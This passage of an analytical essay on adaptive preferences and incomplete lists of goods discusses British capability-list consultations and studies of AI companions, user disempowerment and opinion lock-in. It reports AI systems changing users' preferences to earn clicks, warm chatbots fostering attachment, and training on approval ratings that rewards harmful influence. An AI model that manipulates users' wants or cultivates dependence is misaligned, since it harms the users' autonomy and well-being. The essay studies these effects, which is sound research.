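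Children corrected the adults more directly. A draft list for children had left out paid work, rest and holidays, taking part in the local community and having money of one's own, because the drafters assumed these were matters for adults. Children, teenagers and parents mentioned holidays, pocket money, knowing people in the neighbourhood and, for teenagers, a job. After the workshops and a comparison with other official documents, nearly everything the drafters had removed went back in, with the vote as the main exception. Discussion alone was almost enough to identify the missing goods, but the children could see adults enjoying most of them and had some experience of them.

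Several suggestions come close to what the imagined country lacks. When asked what people need to flourish, four young adults in East Anglia included "having something to strive for". Older people wanted to do something useful and not be made to feel redundant. This is mildly encouraging, because people in a comfortable country thought of such things without help. But they still had other people around them striving in schools, jobs and sports.

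### What the sorting hides

Burchardt and Vizard report that everything the children and parents proposed fell within their ten existing headings, and that nothing the transgender participants proposed lay entirely outside them. This is weak evidence that the list was nearly complete, because the headings were very broad. With headings such as "productive and valued activities" and "individual, family and social life", it is difficult to think of a good that would not fit under one of them.

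The researchers entered every suggestion into a spreadsheet, including a child's demand for chocolate cake, and sorted them by heading. Sorting can lose some of a suggestion's meaning. On the children's list, "be able to experiment" became "pursue independent interests", but a child may pursue an interest for years without ever trying anything that might fail. The official in the imagined country did something similar when he recorded the boatbuilder's complaint as boredom.

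The groups in Wales, like the transgender participants, mentioned something under every heading except "life". Presumably they took staying alive for granted, as Conradie and Robeyns would predict, and were not indifferent to it. A researcher who removed from a list whatever people failed to mention would therefore have removed life, the most important item on it.

A later paper, *Developing and agreeing a capability list in the British context*, checked the list against what existing social surveys showed about people's values. It found broad support for nine of the ten headings. It could not check the tenth, "life", because the surveys had no questions about the right to life, a gap that was harmless only because everyone already knew that life mattered.

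Burchardt and Vizard recommended reviewing the list regularly, perhaps every three years, and named groups to consult next, including people with mental health problems, people with learning difficulties, and Gypsies and Travellers. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Measurement framework for equality and human rights* (2017) later replaced its earlier frameworks and supports its reports to Parliament every three years. But an agency can publish regular reports on how people are doing under each heading without searching for missing headings.

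### Safeguards that do not wait for complaint

People in these cases never came to want a good that nobody around them knew about. When discussion worked almost alone, as with the children's list, the participants already had some of the good or could see others who had it. In the other cases, discussion came with money, outside help or a list that someone else had written. A committee that wanted to find unlisted goods would therefore need a way to bring in knowledge the participants lack, starting before anyone complains.

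One is regular comparison with outsiders, who ended the silence near Mahbubnagar and may have raised hopes in Khayelitsha. This fails if the outsiders' list is missing the same goods, and outsiders also tend to recommend what they know. The mentors in Khayelitsha were businesswomen, and the women chose small businesses. They needed the income anyway, but they might have chosen differently if their mentors had been musicians.

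Before an arrangement changes, somebody can write down how people live and what they expect to lose. Such a record can preserve information that outsiders cannot supply. The British exercise suggests keeping people's original words as well as the official summary, so that a later reader with different ideas could sort the suggestions again and notice that experimenting differs from pursuing an interest. But a record helps only if somebody reads it, and it may omit what its writer took for granted.

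A living community can do more than a record because it can teach. If a few villages still built boats, the daughter could visit them, ask questions and stay long enough to learn. This is a reason to protect groups that keep up other ways of life and to consult them early. It would have been a good reason to give Gypsies and Travellers priority in Britain.

But such groups are fragile. An administration that measures them by its own list will find them short of comfort or safety and try to help, perhaps by offering their children better prospects elsewhere. Burchardt and Vizard hold that a person's freedom to leave a group takes priority even when leaving damages the group. That seems right, since otherwise children would have to stay in a hard life so that strangers could learn from it. But a group may then disappear as its members freely choose to leave. A group that keeps its members by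 pressure is no better as a source, because their loyalty may be as habitual as the daughter's indifference.

Trial periods, such as reopening a yard in one district, rely less on anyone's testimony. The administration could compare people who had worked there for two years with people who had left such work. The trial would have to last long enough for beginners to become competent, and many people would drop out before then. It would also need teachers, so it would work much better while some boatbuilders were still alive. Some goods cannot be tried on a small scale. Twenty people who learn a dying language together still cannot find out what it is like to live in a town where everyone speaks it.

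The committee could also schedule searches for omissions, with a rule that an absence of complaints does not count as a result. The searchers would report anything that fitted the headings badly, such as the tombstone in Khayelitsha, and have a small budget for trying some of it out. The danger is that the search becomes routine, and officials who think their list is complete fit everything under an existing heading.

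Using several safeguards helps only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of the five has an even chance of missing a particular good. If they fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is one in 32. If the same office chooses the visitors, files the records, funds the villages, designs the trials and runs the searches, all from the same list, the safeguards will tend to miss the same things, and the chance could be close to one in two. The committee would do better to give some of the money to people who disagree with it and let them decide what to look for.

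## Evidence from people using AI systems

The objective a company gives an AI system works as a list of goods. A system trained to win clicks or approving ratings supplies whatever wins them, and it supplies other things people value only when those things also win clicks or ratings. Hundreds of millions of people now use AI systems, so researchers can begin to check whether users stop missing what the systems leave out.

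In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that it is difficult to specify an objective completely and correctly. He therefore proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want, learn it from them and defer to them. Such a machine could recover a good that its designers forgot, as long as its users still wanted it. It would do less for the boatbuilder's daughter, because it would correctly learn that she has no wish to build anything and would become more certain of this the longer it watched her.

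Russell also warns that an algorithm rewarded for clicks on posts can either choose better posts or change its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which a system converts Bob to conspiracy theories. The boatbuilder's wants, by contrast, faded only because her yard had closed, and the administration was not trying to change them. When a system gets more reward by changing its users, their new wants are poor evidence that wants fade by themselves. Only that kind of fading, called passive adaptation, supports the argument that a revision can fail without manipulation.

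### Wanting a companion and liking it

AI companions are chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials with 3,534 adults in Britain. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of a language model to make it warmer or colder. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about itself, while the coldest was formal and distant. In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 people had a single conversation with one version and answered more questions a month later.

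After each conversation, people in the main trial rated how engaging they found the system on a scale from 0 to 100. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points higher in the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time.

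Wanting changed differently from liking. In weekly reports, people in every group became sadder about their conversations ending. This sadness grew faster among people with warm versions, although most of the increase came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. People with warm versions also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. On the final day, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. Yet participants' sense that the system understood them declined over the month, again faster with the warm versions.

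Kirk and colleagues found that about 23% of participants came to want the AI system more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person will follow this pattern. After a month, people with warm and cold versions did not differ measurably in emotional health, loneliness or social connections.

An administration that tracked only demand would conclude from these results that people needed more companionship from machines. If it also asked people whether they felt understood, it would learn that something was missing. Participants could still tell the difference after four weeks, which is evidence against the idea that people quickly adapt to whatever a system provides.

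The researchers designed the warm versions to encourage closeness, so users' attachment to them is not evidence of passive adaptation. Kirk and colleagues note that companies often train systems on ratings of single conversations, where warmth is most appealing. By their measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment. Ordinary training may therefore reward models for encouraging closeness even if no developer intends to make users dependent.

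The cold versions provide a better test because nobody designed them to be likeable. People still liked them more as the weeks passed, perhaps because their tastes were adapting to what they had. They might also have learned how to use the system, though they did not find it noticeably more helpful over time. Either way, the trial did not measure whether they had lost any of their wish for warmth, which they could still get from friends and family.

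Other studies of companions have found both benefits and harms. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness for up to a week, about as well as talking to a human stranger did. In a six-week study, college students who received a companion designed for wellness ended up with better well-being than students who did not. But another study found that texting a randomly assigned student every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion. (The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped.)

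*Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reports that heavy, emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and worsen loneliness, particularly among people with little support. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) also links sustained use to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being.

These findings suggest that people can use a substitute for friendship and still feel the lack of friends. But a correlation between AI use and loneliness is weak evidence of this, because lonely people may be more likely to use AI.

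Even if AI users are lonelier than other people, their loneliness may have partly faded. Suppose people who later use AI start at 8 on a ten-point loneliness scale and everyone else starts at 4. If the AI users adapt and drop to 6, they will still report more loneliness than the others, even though their loneliness has fallen by a quarter. A survey taken at a single time would miss that change, and it could not separate passive adaptation from the effects of products that companies design to keep people talking.

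The absence of friendship is also easy to notice. Most people who use AI companions today have presumably had human friends, so they know what a friend is like. A generation that grew up with only AI companions might not report that friendship was missing.

### Approval and regret

Some people also use AI for decisions or wording that they once had to work out themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. They used other AI models to rate how likely each conversation was to have such effects.

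The most common severe risk, that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of conversations about software development.

Some users repeatedly asked Claude to write their romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. Claude also supplied the emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Some people who sent such messages regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They evidently still cared about speaking for themselves, and regret like theirs could prompt a developer to change the system.

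Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. They found signs that users had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations and had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048%. They found no case in which a user's value judgments had actually become distorted, but they warn that people may not notice such a change or may not mention it to a chatbot. People whose preferences had adapted would have nothing to regret, so the method is least informative about them, even though they are the people most relevant to the argument.

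In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with at least a moderate risk received a larger share of positive ratings than average. That share was also above average when users had adopted distorted beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their values, presumably because many regretted it. A company that trained a system on these ratings alone would therefore reward some kinds of harmful influence.

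It is less clear that Anthropic's training did so. Developers often use a preference model, a program that predicts which of several replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues used one to select from up to 32 replies to prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment. This barely changed how often the reply took over the user's judgment. Users' wish to hand over decisions may explain much of what the researchers saw, since most of the users asked outright for verdicts and scripts.

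Even a perfect version of this study would not count the boatbuilder's daughter as disempowered. Under its definitions, losing a skill is disempowering only if a person needs the skill to see the world accurately or to live by her values. For example, Sharma and colleagues do not consider people disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The daughter understands her comfortable life well, holds her own values and acts on them. The definitions are reasonable for a study of harmful conversations, but they use the values people already have as the standard.

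### Opinions that systems learn and repeat

AI could also make a missing good easier to find. A chatbot trained on centuries of memoirs and philosophy could tell the committee in the imagined country about difficult accomplishments within seconds. That would be a good reply to premise 4, that nothing else tells people what is missing. But developers also train chatbots on what current users say and prefer, and a chatbot that relied mainly on this might leave out the same goods that users do.

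Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model this kind of loop. Each person in a group estimates the same quantity from repeated, imperfect observations. An AI system combines everyone's opinions and announces the result. People treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The system then gathers their strengthened opinions, and the process repeats.

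The outcome depends on the number of people multiplied by the weight the system gives each person and by the weight each person gives the system. If the product is 1 or less, everyone eventually finds the truth, but if it is more than 1, they never do. For example, 100 people find the truth when both weights are 0.08, which gives a product of 0.64, but become confident of something false when both are 0.12, which gives 1.44. A larger group does not always make the outcome worse, because people may give less weight to a system that represents millions of people than to a few friends.

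Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of such a loop in 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with early ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in what users wrote. Over time, this variety decreased among users of GPT-4 but increased among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates. Among the most active 1% of users, the estimated effect of updates on variety was negative in all six versions of the analysis, but statistically significant in only two. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence because something else may have changed when the models did.

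The study is about beliefs, and people who write about fewer ideas do not necessarily want fewer things. Still, its mechanism is closer to the argument about incomplete lists than the effects of warm companions are, because the system in the model is not rewarded for changing people. It only learns opinions and repeats them.

The model also includes an optimistic assumption, that everyone in it keeps getting new evidence of the truth. People who have never had a particular good get no such evidence about it. If the committee consulted a system that had learned mainly from its own citizens, the committee might take the system's five goods as independent support for the official list.

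### Proposals to govern how preferences change

Some researchers want developers to manage how AI systems change people's preferences. In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose five constraints that a system should satisfy while trying to improve someone's life. The last column of the table applies each constraint to a person who has stopped wanting an unlisted good.

| Constraint | What it requires | Effect after the want has faded |
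|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little conflict among a person's urges, goals, commitments and values | Conflict may decrease, because one of the competing wants has gone |
| Reflective endorsement | The person approves of what happened, judging by her preferences at the end | She approves, because her preferences have adapted |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to those she would have had under a baseline policy | The change is visible if people under the baseline still want the good |
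| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape her preferences do not grow | She may have no false belief to correct |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The system keeps her options open when it is unsure what she wants | Her steady indifference gives it little reason to be unsure |

Bounded influence is the most promising of the five. In the earlier illustrative model, people's desire for an unlisted good falls from 0.20, and complaints end in year 13. Suppose a rule forbids this desire from differing by more than 0.05 from that in a baseline country, where it stays at 0.20. The difference would exceed the limit in year 4, nine years before complaints end, and would remain above it long afterward.

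This comparison works only if the baseline is right and someone measures the relevant desire. If people in the baseline country had also lost the good, there would be no difference. A survey about five listed goods would not measure a desire for a sixth.

Kanwal and Tran suggest getting around the second problem by comparing what people choose in the same situation. For example, researchers could give people from both countries a free Saturday and see what they do. Even if the researchers hadn't thought of accomplishment beforehand, they might notice that people from one country never made anything. They would still have to judge which differences were losses.

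In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind study personal assistants with a mathematical model. Each assistant keeps a running average of its user's past values and pulls the user towards it. Social conditions change, and the user slowly learns which values suit the new conditions. With the paper's default settings and steady change, the formula for a single user puts her 40 steps behind current conditions, compared with 20 if the assistant has no influence.

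The user is unlikely to notice, because the assistant is only 10 steps behind her. In the model, people decide how much to use an assistant by how well it matches their own values, so they keep using one that agrees with them even when both their values and the assistant's are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". They propose that the assistant reduce its influence when the user's values no longer fit her surroundings.

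To do that, the assistant would have to measure how well she fits her surroundings. More importantly, fitting one's surroundings is different from having what is good, and Tomašev and colleagues say they are not making an ethical claim. The boatbuilder's daughter fits her country perfectly, so the assistant would find no gap. An out-of-date assistant might have served her mother better, because it could have reminded her for years how much she used to like building boats.

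Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, address a problem closer to that of a missing good. They argue that institutions lose information about what people value when they turn those values into numbers. For example, a person's wish for meaningful connection is measured as time spent on an app, then as daily users and finally as quarterly revenue. In education, political pressure focuses debate on test scores, so the shared aim of raising creative or well-rounded citizens goes "unarticulated". They propose "thick models of value", which would record people's reasons for wanting something and distinguish lasting values from passing tastes and addictions.

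Such a model could have helped the boatbuilder when she first complained. An official who recorded why she missed building boats would have been less likely to attribute her complaint to boredom and arrange better entertainment. But the proposal is still mostly theoretical, and it would help her daughter less because she has no complaint to explain.

Edelman and colleagues point out a related difficulty with questions about preferences. To find out whether someone values integrity, an interviewer has to ask about particular conflicts, such as one between honesty and kindness, and must already understand integrity to know which conflicts to ask about. They use this to criticize methods that record only preferences. But anyone building a thick model also has to choose questions, and won't think to ask about a value that nobody has thought of.

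Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, proposes judging AI by how much it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish. She does not treat satisfaction as proof of benefit, because a system may become very good at satisfying wants that it has helped to "induce, intensify, or narrow". Sen gives the same reply to the case of the contented widows. Both approaches are limited because someone must decide which dimensions of flourishing to measure.

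None of these proposals would reliably detect an unlisted good by itself. Bounded influence comes closest, since it could show that people had changed even if they were satisfied. It would work best alongside safeguards suggested by public list-making, such as consulting old records and people who live differently, which could help someone decide whether the change was a loss.

### A study over years

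No study has yet followed people through the long-term loss of an unlisted good. The trials of AI companions lasted weeks, and Sharma and colleagues did not follow users from one conversation to the next. Qiu and colleagues studied a year of conversations but did not ask what people missed. Even for companionship, which many researchers now study, *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes realistic data over time as scarce.

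A longer study could start with an activity that AI systems make less necessary and that is not included in their objectives, such as finding one's own words for a difficult conversation. Researchers would record how often people did this before they had an assistant and how much it mattered to them. They would then follow people with and without assistants for several years, asking open questions about what was missing. At the end, everyone would go without an assistant for a few months, long enough to regain some skill, and then say whether they wanted to go back to using one.

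The researchers could also distinguish passive adaptation from rewarded influence. Some participants would use an assistant that kept learning from their approval, and others would use one that never learned from it and wasn't designed to encourage dependence. If both groups stopped caring about finding their own words at about the same rate, the more likely cause would be a lack of occasions to look for them. If only the first group stopped caring, the more likely cause would be the system's training.

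Adults in such a study would still remember life before the assistant. To learn about people like the boatbuilder's daughter, researchers would have to include children who had never needed to find the words themselves and compare them with children who had. That comparison will become harder as fewer children grow up without an assistant.
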